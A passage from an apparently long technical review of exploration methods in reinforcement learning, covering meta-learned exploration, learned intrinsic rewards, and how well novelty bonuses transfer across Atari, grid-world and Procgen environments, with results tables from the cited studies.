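| No credit from later episodes | $w = 0$ | About the same as with all three | 0.41 |

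The results for repetition and memory follow almost from logic alone. With $n = 1$ the arms change after every pull, so no discovery is useful, and the standard bandit methods also score about zero.

The last row is more surprising, because an agent with $w = 0$ has no stated reason to explore. Rentschler and Roberts suspect an accidental form of Thompson sampling, a classic method that keeps a range of plausible values for each arm. It draws one value at random from each range and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm that the agent knows little about has a wide range, so it sometimes produces the highest draw. They suggest that the language model's estimates vary with the details of its history, much like these random draws, but they have no theory to establish this. In Frozen Lake, where the agent must plan over several steps, ignoring later episodes did lower the score.

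The paper's title overstates what these experiments show. The agent learned from records of random play, so random actions had already done the exploring its training needed. In the corridor with 20 junctions, such records would almost never contain the reward, and the agent would have had nothing to learn from. Reward alone produced sensible behaviour only after training, in a new environment. Even that behaviour was inconsistent in Frozen Lake, where the agent sometimes never found the goal or kept walking into walls.

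### How training can teach an agent not to explore

An agent can meet all three conditions and still learn not to explore. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) tested RL² on bandits with one safe arm that always gives a reward of 0.5. The other arms give 0 on average, but the best of them usually gives well above 0.5. In four of the five training runs, the agent learned to pull only the safe arm, for a total reward of exactly 50 in 100 pulls, while Thompson sampling averaged 123.3. RL² did well when the safe arm gave 0 instead.

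The two boxes help explain this. Exploring helps only if the agent then uses what it has found, which it can't do reliably at the start of training. Suppose an agent with three tries opens B first, then picks the better box with probability $q$ on each of the other two. It collects $0.8 + q$ on average, while an agent that always opens A collects 1.5, so exploring collects more only if $q$ is above 0.7. An untrained agent that picks at random after opening B has a $q$ of 0.5 and collects 1.3. Training therefore makes it less likely to open B, and once it stops, it can't practise using what B reveals.

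Norman and Clune's remedy is to train two policies. The exploit policy maximises the reward of its own episode, given a record of earlier exploration. The explore policy succeeds if the exploit episode that follows does better than the previous ones, whatever reward the explore policy collects. After training, they test how many episodes to explore before switching to the exploit policy. The combined method earned an average reward of 127.7 on the bandits with a safe arm. In random mazes where each goal could be a treasure or a trap, it averaged 0.47, compared with at most 0.64 for perfect play. The RL² agents had learned to spin on the spot in these mazes and scored exactly 0.

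This brings back a separate incentive to explore, though that incentive is measured in task reward. It also removes a safeguard, because penalties no longer deter the explore policy. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot cook that tries a new recipe and endangers people or damages the kitchen. They suggest adding a safety penalty, which a designer would have to write.

### Scoring a policy by its best attempt

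Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, also get exploration from reward alone, but they don't need a collection of tasks. They start from the observation that exploring is pointless for an agent that will never get another try. Their objective, ReMax, therefore scores a policy by the best of $M$ attempts:

$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu_{a_1}, \dots, \mu_{a_M})\big]$$

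Here $a_1, \dots, a_M$ are independent draws from the policy $\pi$, and $\mu_a$ is the value of action $a$, which the agent may not know for certain. The average is over both the draws and the agent's uncertainty.

With one attempt at the two boxes, the best policy always opens A. With two attempts, the best policy opens B with probability 0.4 each time and scores 0.58, compared with 0.5 for always opening A. Some randomness helps because a policy that always makes the same choice gains nothing from its second attempt. Once the agent knows which box is better, the best policy always opens that box.

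Since an agent can rarely reload a state to try a second action, Nishimori and colleagues train a network to estimate the value of every action, then use these estimates to calculate the expected maximum over several attempts. The same formula works when the number of attempts, $m$, is not a whole number. They built this objective into PPO, a standard training algorithm, and tested it on four simplified Atari games. It did best with $m$ between 1.2 and 1.4, where it scored higher than PPO with either random network distillation or a bonus for policy entropy.

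On Craftax, a long survival and crafting game, the new method reached 11.9% of the maximum reward with $m = 1.2$, compared with 9.3% for plain PPO and 11.7% for PPO with an entropy bonus. At $m = 1.4$ it dropped to 10.8%, so a designer still has to tune $m$. Nishimori and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents seemed to explore by acting more randomly, and they found no clear sign of deep exploration, in which an agent plans many steps ahead. So there is little reason yet to expect this version to solve the corridor. Pass@k training of language models uses a similar objective.

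### Learning the bonus itself

Meta-reinforcement learning can also produce a reward function, which a designer then uses to train new agents. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, represent the reward function as a recurrent network that reads everything an agent has done since it began learning. They train it by repeating three steps:

1. They give an agent with a random policy a new task.
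2. The agent learns over many episodes, using only the rewards that the network gives it.
3. They work out how different rewards would have changed the agent's learning, and adjust the network so that future agents collect more task reward over their whole training.

In one grid world, the goal is invisible and stays in the same place throughout an agent's training. Because exploring was useful only until the agent found the goal, the network learned to reward the agent for visiting new places until then, and for going straight back to the goal afterwards. Pathak and colleagues' forward-model bonus and a count-based bonus both kept distracting the agent after it had found the goal.

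In a second world, object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with new values for each agent. The learned reward led agents to try A and C, avoid B, and then go to whichever of A and C was worth more. In a third world, objects A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. Shortly before each swap, the network began to penalise the agent's usual behaviour, which made its policy more random and helped it adapt.

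Zheng and colleagues then changed the agent by swapping left with right and up with down, adding diagonal moves, or using a different learning algorithm. The learned reward still helped in each case, because it depends on what happens in the environment and not on which action the agent takes. An RL² policy did poorly with the swapped controls. With the original controls, it did better than agents trained with the learned reward, because it had already learned to move around and they started from scratch.

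### Searching for a curiosity program

A trained reward network only works on the kind of input it was trained on. If it learned from pictures of a grid, it cannot process a list of joint angles. In *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) therefore searched for a short program to calculate the bonus. They expected code to generalise to more varied environments than network weights, because a program can specify "a network that turns a state into 32 features" without fixing the format of the state. That network would process images in a game and lists of numbers in a robot task. In both cases, only the program is transferred, and the network starts with fresh weights and learns in the new environment.

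A program could have up to seven operations, including neural networks, memories of recent inputs and comparisons. Alet and colleagues discarded duplicates and programs that could not work, which left about 52,000. They scored a program by how many different squares an agent visited in a simple grid world when the program supplied the agent's only reward. To save time, they used each program's operations to predict how promising it was, ran only about half of the programs and stopped weak ones early. The search took the equivalent of 13 days on one graphics processor.

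The winning program used only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the resulting state. It then compares the network's predictions for the states before and after each step, and gives a large bonus if they differ. The network gradually learns to imitate the agent's policy, so the agent gets the most reward by moving between states in which it tends to act differently. Of the best 16 programs, 13 were variants of this one, and Alet and colleagues knew of no earlier bonus like it.

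A second search, in a game about landing a spacecraft on the moon, looked for a way to combine the bonus $i$ with the task reward $r$:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{(1 + i - t/T)\, i + (t/T)\, r}{1 + i}$$

Here $t/T$ is the fraction of training completed. With a bonus of 0.1 and a task reward of 1, the agent receives 0.10 at the start, 0.51 halfway through and 0.92 at the end. The emphasis shifts from the bonus to the task without a designer choosing a bonus coefficient, although someone must decide in advance how long training will last.

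Alet and colleagues tested the best 2,000 programs on the moon-landing game and on acrobot, in which an agent swings up a jointed pendulum. Programs that did well in the grid world usually did well in both. They then tried the best 16 on two simulated robots, the ant and a one-legged "hopper". The table gives the range of plausible average rewards for each group.

| Source of the bonus | Ant | Hopper |
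|---|---|---|
| Constants or random noise | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
| Programs from the search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Published bonuses | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

The programs transferred widely, given that they were chosen in a single grid world. But on the robots they only matched the published bonuses, and each was run only twice there. The search also started from building blocks that researchers had used in their own bonuses, so its results partly reflect those researchers' judgement about what matters.

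A more recent comparison gives a reason for caution about code in general. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied learned update rules, not bonuses, and found that formulas did not scale well to algorithms with many inputs or a memory. Zheng and colleagues' reward function has a memory of the agent's whole training, so it may be hard to turn into a short formula. Goldie and colleagues also found that language models can propose good algorithms after relatively few trials if they start from a good one.

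### What the training tasks leave out

The main objection to this view is that what an agent learns reflects the tasks it trained on. Suppose box B is full only 10% of the time during training. With three tries, an agent earns 1.2 on average if it starts with B and 1.5 if it always opens A, so a well-trained agent never opens B. If it later moves to a world where B is full 40% of the time, it will keep opening A and never find out that B is now full more often, whereas a novelty bonus would at least have made it try B.

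Supporters see it as a strength that a learned algorithm, as Wang and colleagues put it, "is configured to exploit structure in the training domain". Exploiting that structure is how RL² could compete with methods that theorists designed by hand. It remains unclear how much of the structure a new task must share for the learned algorithm to work well on it.

Tests with a simulated robot arm had mixed results. Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, trained a reward network on tasks such as pressing a button or closing a door. New agents then had only 4,000 steps to learn. When the new task differed only in where things were, agents with the learned reward succeeded more often than agents with a detailed hand-written one. Agents with the learned reward performed poorly on kinds of task absent from its training.

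*METTA* (2026) reports better results on the same family of benchmarks. Its agent, which stores useful evidence from earlier episodes, beat other methods by up to about 40 percentage points on kinds of task it had not trained on. However, all these tasks use the same arm, controls and type of observation, and the agent's internal representations placed the new tasks close to related training tasks. The result is good evidence for transfer to new tasks in a familiar setting but little evidence about transfer to new domains.

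One reply is to train on a much wider range of tasks. Norman and Clune cite DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which trained on a curriculum of varied challenges and adapted about as quickly as people to complex new ones. But they note that it always maximised the reward of its current episode, so its success may depend on tasks where exploring doesn't require giving up reward. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies meta-reinforcement learning to language models.

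Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested a learned reward on a new task and a new temptation. The agent, which acts in a grid world, has four "needs" that it satisfies by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. It earns a reward when its needs fall. A search set the 12 numbers that determine how much each event counts, how far it reduces the need and how quickly the need returns. Metoyer chose the best candidate using two tasks with doors and keys, then tested it on a third.

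On the third task, the reward chosen by the search beat both training without a bonus and an episodic novelty bonus, but only 4 of 20 agents solved the task. All 20 solved it with an earlier hand-designed reward, which used knowledge of the task by counting picking up the key and opening the locked door.

Metoyer then added an action that set all the needs to zero with no penalty, so the agent could get reward without making progress on the task. In one of the two tasks used to choose the reward, the average success rate over training fell from 83% to 14%, lower than with no bonus. The search had tested rewards only in worlds without this shortcut, so it could not select for rewards that held up when the shortcut was available.

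## Does one bonus work in environments it was not tuned for?

Reusing a published bonus with its published settings saves a designer from searching for a new reward, but only if those settings also suit the new environment. The 54-environment study of curiosity provides little evidence on this, because most of its agents had no task reward for the bonus to interfere with. A stricter test adds the bonus to the task reward, keeps the learning algorithm fixed, and includes environments where random exploration is already enough.

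### One learning algorithm, 60 Atari games

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues tested whether bonuses tuned on one Atari game worked on others. They used a few games in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) and 60 in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021). Earlier papers had paired each new bonus with a different learning algorithm and amount of training, so it was hard to tell how much the bonus contributed. Taïga and colleagues added every bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to the standard Atari agent of the time. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, as was usual, and kept those settings for the other games.

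The table gives scores after 200 million frames. The agents with a bonus also took ε-greedy random actions, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding the bonus. The last column is for noisy networks, which use no bonus and explore by adding random noise to the agent's network weights. The first seven games are the ones researchers had classed as hard to explore, with rare rewards.

| Game | ε-greedy only | Random network distillation | Pseudo-counts | Forward-model error | Noisy networks |
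|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −2 | −7 | −36 | −16 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
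| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 3,232 | 2,229 | 4,936 | 9,719 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 2,675 | 12,133 | 11,595 | 9,556 |

Every bonus helped on Montezuma's Revenge, where pseudo-counts, from 2016, did about as well as random network distillation, from 2018. None clearly helped on the other six hard games, and on Gravitar every bonus cut the score by more than a quarter. On Chopper Command, random network distillation cut the score by almost four fifths. Over all 60 games, its final score was higher than plain ε-greedy's on 25, lower on 34 and equal on one. Many of those differences are small enough to be chance, but they certainly don't show a general improvement. Noisy networks scored higher than ε-greedy on 44 games.

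This is partly because the agent had improved. Researchers had called these games hard because an older agent failed at them with ε-greedy exploration. On Venture, for instance, Burda and colleagues' agent scored 0 without a bonus and 1,859 with one, whereas Rainbow scored 1,592 without one. Taïga and colleagues suspect that this is due to one of Rainbow's components, which stores past experience and replays the important parts more often. An agent that can replay a rare success many times has less need for a bonus that leads it back there.

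They also tested whether the choice of tuning game or too little training could explain the poor results. Montezuma's Revenge may be an odd game to tune on, so they retuned pseudo-counts and random network distillation on five easier games. Scores rose on some of those five, but not on easy games outside the set. For both bonuses, though, the best coefficient was the smallest they tried in this second search, so an even smaller one might have done less harm. When they extended training to a billion frames, random network distillation kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge, but no other bonus gained on the hard games, and some scores fell.

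This is strong evidence that success on Montezuma's Revenge does not carry over to Atari games in general. It is weaker evidence about how well random network distillation can perform, because Taïga and colleagues used only the bonus formula, without other techniques from the original paper that contributed to its final score.

### Adjusting the coefficient during training

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) accepts the negative result and attributes it to the way designers combine the two rewards. The policy that maximises task reward plus bonus generally differs from the one that maximises task reward alone. Early in training every square is new, so an agent may settle for collecting bonuses even where the task rewards are easy to find.

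Their method, EIPO, trains two policies, one on the task reward alone and one on this mixture:

$$r = (1+\alpha)\, r_{\text{task}} + b$$

Here $b$ is the bonus, already multiplied by its usual coefficient. The method compares how much task reward the two policies earn, raising $\alpha$ if the mixed policy earns less and lowering it if the mixed policy earns more. At $\alpha = 4$, the task reward counts five times as much as it did at the start. While neither policy has found any task reward, they are tied, so $\alpha$ doesn't change and the agent keeps exploring.

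Chen and colleagues tested EIPO mainly with random network distillation. The ordinary bonus did much better than no bonus on Montezuma's Revenge but much worse on James Bond, and EIPO matched the better of the two on each game. They report consistent gains across 61 Atari games. But in Taïga and colleagues' experiments, the same bonus had slightly raised the score on James Bond, from 722 to 840. The two teams used different learning algorithms, so whether a bonus helps may depend on the algorithm as well as the game.

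EIPO is a good way to avoid tuning $\beta$ separately for every game. It cannot fix a bonus that rewards the wrong things, because in that case it can only reduce the bonus's weight.

### When the map changes every episode

An Atari game is much the same each time the agent plays it. In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu varied how similar episodes were to each other. In their MultiRoom task, an agent has to cross a series of rooms to reach a goal, and touching a lava wall ends the episode. They trained agents on 1, 3, 5 or 10 maps, or on a new map every episode. The global bonus was $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ counts visits over all of training. The episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit in an episode and 0 after that.

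The table gives average rewards over five runs. The best possible reward is about 1, and agents without a bonus scored close to 0 on every task.

| Task | Maps | What the bonus counts | Global | Episodic | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 1 | Positions | 0.99 | 0.83 | |
| MultiRoom | 3 | Positions | 0.59 | 0.92 | |
| MultiRoom | 10 | Positions | 0.02 | 0.78 | |
| MultiRoom | Unlimited | Positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
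| MultiRoom | Unlimited | Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| KeyRoom | Unlimited | Messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Corridors | 1 | Positions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

With ten maps, the global bonus was already useless. The agent uses up the bonus for the top left corner on early maps, so it has no incentive to go there on a later map where that corner contains the goal. The episodic bonus avoids this because it resets every episode.

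The episodic bonus fails for a different reason in the Corridors task, which has several dead ends and always uses the same map. If an episode is just long enough to walk down one of ten corridors, all ten give the same episodic bonus, so an agent that settles on one has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the right one. A global bonus shrinks in the corridors the agent has already tried, which encourages the agent to try the others.

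Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu explain both results with one quantity. Let $\psi(s)$ be the feature that the bonus counts, such as the agent's position. For each value $z$ of that feature in version $c$ of the environment, they define

$$V_c(z) = \min_{s:\,\psi(s)=z} V^*(s)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return that the best policy would collect from state $s$ onwards, and the minimum covers the states that the agent can reach in that version. If $V_c(z)$ is similar in every version, a global bonus works, because the agent only has to discover the valuable features once. If it changes a lot, as it does for positions when the goal moves, the agent needs an episodic bonus.

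This also explains why the table shows the global bonus scoring 0.00 on an unlimited number of MultiRoom maps when it counted positions and 0.99 when it counted the game's text messages. Unlike a pair of coordinates, a message such as "The door opens!" means progress on every map. In KeyRoom, where the agent has to fetch a key, neither bonus solved the task by counting positions. So the choice of feature can matter more than the choice between a global and an episodic bonus, and choosing the feature well takes some knowledge of the task.

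For designers who can't tell how much their versions have in common, the three researchers suggest multiplying the two bonuses. A position that the agent has reached for the first time in this episode and the hundredth time overall then earns $1 \times 1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, and a second visit in the same episode earns nothing. Multiplying works better than adding because the global bonus becomes too small to make much difference to a sum. Suppose the agent has visited one place 100 times and another 400 times before this episode. Adding the bonuses gives about 1.1 and 1.05, so the agent has little reason to prefer the first place, whereas multiplying them gives about 0.1 and 0.05, which makes the first bonus twice as large as the second.

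The product of the two bonuses did well on all four tasks tested with hand-chosen features. The version with learned features multiplied E3B, an episodic bonus, by random network distillation, a global one. On 16 MiniHack tasks, its median score was significantly higher than that of E3B alone, while adding the two bonuses brought no meaningful improvement. In Habitat's simulated houses, the product explored better than the global bonus but worse than E3B. On Montezuma's Revenge, it nearly matched random network distillation, while E3B alone did poorly. The product is therefore the best default in this group for an unfamiliar environment, though a designer who knows which kind of novelty matters can sometimes do better.

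### What the formula leaves out

Two implementations of the same bonus can produce very different results. Yuan, Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *RLeXplore*, rewrote eight published bonuses in one code library and compared their results with earlier ones. In a small grid world where the agent needs a key to open a door, the success rate rose from 0% to 82% with random network distillation and from 20% to 83% with forward-model error. But on a larger version of the same task, one bonus's score fell from 25% to 12%.

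Whether a bonus works in a new environment depends largely on implementation choices that look minor. Random network distillation earned no reward in Super Mario Bros. unless the program rescaled each image by the running average and spread of earlier ones. Almost every bonus failed unless the program rescaled the bonus itself. The best choice also changed with the environment. One way of setting a network's initial weights was better for random network distillation in Mario but worse in the grid world, and no single update rate for the bonus networks was best everywhere.

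Yuan and colleagues found that bonuses helped more in one maze than across many, as the MultiRoom results also suggest. In a single maze, the agent with no bonus never found the goal, and the bonuses helped a lot, especially when the agent estimated future task reward and future bonus separately. With 200 mazes, the agent with no bonus reached the goal half the time, and adding bonuses did not significantly improve the results. Some of those mazes put the goal close to the start, where the agent found it without a bonus. On random Mario levels, where the bonus was the agents' only reward, episodic bonuses did best, and combining two bonuses worked better than using either alone.

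Bonus formulas don't specify the agent's memory either. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) combined two episodic bonuses with six kinds of network, five with a memory and one without. They used the same bonus coefficient throughout and ran each combination ten times. In their hardest task, MysteryPath, the agent must follow an invisible path to a goal. A step off the path sends it back, but the path stays the same, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can find the way.

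They also changed the task reward. One version subtracts 1/128 for each step off the path, where 128 is the maximum number of steps in an episode. Another adds 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. The table gives success rates with and without E3B for five of the six networks.

| Network | Reward for success only | With E3B | Small penalty added | With E3B | Reward for progress added | With E3B |
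|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| GRU | 14% | 18% | 0% | 17% | 31% | 18% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 34% | 0% | 31% | 44% | 31% |
| RetNet | 16% | 56% | 0% | 55% | 75% | 61% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% | 0% | 58% | 67% | 65% |

When the task rewarded only success, the E3B bonus raised the success rate by 46 percentage points for one network and 4 for another. It made the agent without a memory worse, because that agent could not remember the path it had found. When the task already rewarded progress, E3B lowered the success rate of four of the five networks with a memory, probably because its constant bonuses interfered with a signal that was already good.

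Results differed on other tasks. In one, the agent has to look at an object near the start and remember it at a distant fork. Agents using GRU or RetNet performed at chance without a bonus and succeeded more than 90% of the time with E3B. In another, where the agent only repeats a list of symbols backwards and cannot affect what it sees, neither bonus made a meaningful difference.

The penalty had the largest effect. Every agent without a bonus ended at exactly 0%, although the best policy never leaves the path and so never incurs the penalty. These agents had learned to wander around squares they knew to be safe until time ran out. With either bonus, agents explored beyond those squares, even though one bonus was only 0.3 times the penalty per step. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus does not have to outweigh the penalty to work. But agents receive that bonus only on first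 visits, so it may well have outweighed the penalty on those steps. In the researchers' memory task, which has no comparable safe area, a similar penalty did little harm.

### When a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

A bonus can get an agent to the task reward and still leave it with habits the designer didn't want, such as touring side rooms on the way to the exit. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out when extra reward cannot change which policy is best. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and for each step from $s$ to $s'$ pays the agent

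$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the payments cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0 whenever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent's actions cannot affect. This shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

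In the corridor with 20 junctions, a designer could set $\gamma = 1$ and make the potential 0.05 for each junction the agent has cleared. Each correct turn before the last one then earns 0.05. If the agent takes a wrong turn after six correct ones, the episode ends and the potential drops from 0.3 to 0, so the agent loses the 0.3 it had gained. A detour into a side room and back earns nothing overall, whereas a novelty bonus rewards the agent for entering the room and subtracts nothing when it leaves.

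This shaping helps algorithms that estimate the value of each state, because they learn immediately that a cleared junction is worth something. It doesn't help an algorithm that only compares whole episodes, because the total for a failed episode is still 0. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that the shaping is equivalent to starting the agent with better estimates of state values. But the designer has to know which states are promising, and exploration is usually meant to find that out.

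Malegaonkar and colleagues note that neither of their two bonuses has this form, so either could change the best policy. In their penalty experiment, the best policy stayed the same but every agent still failed, so preserving the best policy does not guarantee success. Metoyer describes a similar case from earlier work, in which solving the task was still the best policy, but agents given an easy action that reset their simulated needs learned to take that action instead.

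In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) tested a count-based bonus, forward-model error and a reward for policy entropy, each with and without Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), a correction that guarantees that any bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. They chose grid worlds that an agent could mostly learn without a bonus, so that they had normal behaviour to compare with.

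The effect of a bonus on the agent's behaviour was measured by comparing the share of time two agents spent on each square and adding up the absolute differences. The total is 0 if the shares are identical and 2 if the agents never use the same squares. A total of 0.5 means that one agent would have to spend a quarter of its time on different squares to match the other.

On four maps, agents with an ordinary bonus differed from the agent without one by 0.27 to 0.99. With GRM the range was 0.32 to 0.79, and GRM brought the agent closer to the behaviour of the one without a bonus in only 5 of 12 comparisons. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that training was too short for GRM's guarantee to show, since it applies to the policy an agent would eventually reach. The measure also lacks a control, because two agents trained separately without a bonus would differ somewhat too, and the study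 does not report by how much.

Whether a bonus helps can depend on the environment. In a room with a locked door, the agent without a bonus failed in two of ten runs, and agents with a count-based bonus learned faster and more reliably. But in a map of four connected rooms, almost every bonus lowered the average return, apparently because the agents kept searching rooms instead of heading for the goal.

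The study's coefficients bear on whether a bonus transfers, because the team tuned them by hand for each map. The coefficient for forward-model error ranged from 0.1 on one map to 0.000001 on another, a factor of 100,000 within a single family of grid worlds. At 0.000001, the bonus is practically switched off. Agents with that bonus learned the task in all ten runs, compared with eight of ten without a bonus, but with a bonus this small the difference may well be chance.

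### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies fixed a complete bonus in advance and tried it on a varied set of new environments. Taïga and colleagues came closest for Atari, but all their games share one kind of screen and controller. Alet and colleagues tested bonus programs from a grid world on simulated robots, with only two runs each.

A decisive experiment would fix every choice that mattered in the studies above: the formula, the coefficient, the features, the rescaling and whether the bonus resets. The researchers would publish these choices before running anything, then train agents in environments that were not used to make them. Some environments should have a single map and others a new map every episode. Some should be easy, because harm from a bonus shows up there. Each agent should be compared with one that has no bonus but is tuned equally well and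 gets the same amount of training. The experiment should also use at least two learning algorithms, since a bonus that helps one may hurt another.

Metoyer's experiment of November 2026 shows that it is practical to fix the evaluation in advance. He published the code, the tests and the rule for choosing a winner on 28 October, before the search for a reward began. He also used a fixed rule to pick the held-out task from four candidates. Under that rule, he rejected one as too easy for agents without the searched reward and two as too hard.

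The search also showed why the final test needs fresh runs. Its three best candidates scored between 0.68 and 0.71 on the runs used to pick them, but their scores each fell by 0.10 to 0.18 when Metoyer trained new agents with the same rewards. When many noisy scores are compared, the highest are partly due to luck. The experiment still had only one held-out task, which came from the same family of grid worlds and used the same learning algorithm.

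A broader version need not be much larger. Testing no bonus, a global bonus and the combined bonus in ten held-out environments, with two learning algorithms and 20 runs of each combination, would take 1,200 training runs. Metoyer's search alone used 1,560, though those were short runs in small grid worlds, and training on 200 million frames of Atari takes far more compute.

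## Does wider exploration in training help on unseen versions of a task?

A trained policy, unlike a bonus formula, can play new levels without further training. The Super Mario tests of curiosity included a small zero-shot experiment, with mixed results. Most of the newer evidence comes from the 16 Procgen games, with the usual 200 training levels.

Once an agent trained on 200 mazes knows the best route through each, more exploring cannot raise its training score. The agent also cannot explore the test mazes in advance, so it isn't obvious that exploring more in training should help there. Researchers have proposed two reasons why it might. First, a habit of searching is harder to memorise than a set of solutions, so an agent that has learned to search can still do so in a new maze. Second, places that are useless in the training levels may resemble places that matter later. If so, visiting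 them in training should improve the ordinary task policy, even if that policy never explores in the new level.

### Searching is harder to memorise than solving

*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) shows the limits of a common remedy for poor transfer, which is to make the agent ignore irrelevant details such as colours. The researchers hid the walls and the goal of a maze, so that the agent saw only its own position and had almost no irrelevant detail to rely on. An agent with a memory still solved about 85% of its 128 training mazes, because it could work out from its movements which maze it was in and follow the route it had memorised. In new mazes it did no better than a random policy.

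They then trained an agent only to explore, using a form of state-entropy maximisation. Its reward at each step is

$$b_t = \log \big\lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \big\rVert$$

where $s_t$ is the current screen, shrunk to 21 × 21 pixels, and $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th most similar screen from earlier in the episode (they used $k = 2$). In Maze, where a mouse looks for cheese, the agent learned to visit every reachable square and to avoid the cheese, since eating it ends the episode.

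The table gives the generalisation gap after training on 200 levels, as a percentage of the training score.

| Game | Agent trained to explore | Agent trained on the task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The exploring agent had the smaller gap in all 16 games except Ninja. Its 1.7% gap on Maze looks lucky, because in another set of runs the gap varied from 7.7% to 19.7% with the choice of $k$. The scoring also makes exploration look somewhat better than it is. The task score in Maze is all or nothing, so an agent that gets stuck once loses the whole score, while an explorer that misses one corridor loses only a little. Even so, the difference is too large and too consistent to dismiss.

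An agent that avoids the cheese can't complete the task on its own, so the full method, ExpGen, also trains ten networks on the task reward and has them vote on actions in the new level. If enough of them choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it follows the exploring policy for a short, random number of steps before returning to the vote. These steps are meant to bring the agent to a state where the networks agree again.

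ExpGen solved 83% of unseen Maze levels, compared with 66% for LEEP, the best earlier method. It also solved 74% of levels in Heist, a maze game with keys and locks. To measure how much the exploring policy contributed, the team replaced it with random actions. The score on Maze fell from 8.2 to 6.2 out of 10, close to the 5.6 scored by PPO, the algorithm the team used to train the ten networks. ExpGen has eleven networks to train, but the extra training is unlikely to explain its higher scores. When the team trained a leading rival method for 100 million steps, the rival's test score on Maze stopped improving after about 25 million.

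A single policy trained on the task reward plus the exploration bonus did only slightly better than PPO. The benefit came from keeping a separate policy for exploration and using it at the right moments.

In most games, the agent rarely or never explored. The team tuned the number of networks that had to agree separately for each game: eight in Heist, six in Maze and four in Jumper. In five games the number was one, so the agent never explored, and in seven others it was two out of ten, a level of agreement the networks will usually reach. A search habit that transfers well is therefore useful mainly in games where the agent has to search.

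### Places that are useless now

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use a 5 × 5 grid to argue for the other reason. In training, the agent always starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. In the test, it starts in the bottom left, so its route begins in the lower rows, which it didn't need to visit for the training task.

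The agent kept a table of estimated returns for every action in every square, so it had no neural network to estimate returns for squares it hadn't visited. One version explored with ε-greedy random actions, and the other favoured actions it had rarely tried. Both soon solved the training task. Over 100 runs, the agent that favoured rarely tried actions reliably found the best route from the new start. The ε-greedy agent did much worse, even at its best setting of 90% random actions.

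Factors other than exploration also affected performance. Two algorithms that learn from whole episodes beat the ε-greedy agent, although their exploration was equally simple. They pass information about a reward straight back to every square on the route, while the ε-greedy agent's algorithm does this more slowly. Neither algorithm did as well as the agent that favoured rare actions.

For games with images, Jiang and colleagues built EDE, which uses five estimates of each action's value. It picks the action with the highest total of

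$$Q(s,a) + \varphi_i \, \sigma(s,a)$$

where $Q$ is the average estimate, $\sigma$ measures how much the five disagree, and $\varphi_i$ is the bonus coefficient of the $i$-th copy of the game. EDE runs 64 copies in parallel, with coefficients from 18 down to about 0.5, so some copies keep exploring widely until training ends. Each of the five estimates is a whole range of possible returns. This lets the method separate disagreement from noise, since the same screen can lead to different returns in different levels. Exploring on both kinds of uncertainty together gave significantly worse results.

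EDE's median score over the 16 games was almost three times that of the algorithm it builds on. The table compares its test scores with those of PPO and ExpGen. Each network was trained in the usual way for Procgen, and the PPO scores come from Zisselman and colleagues' experiments.

| Game | PPO | ExpGen | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 8.3 | 3.4 |
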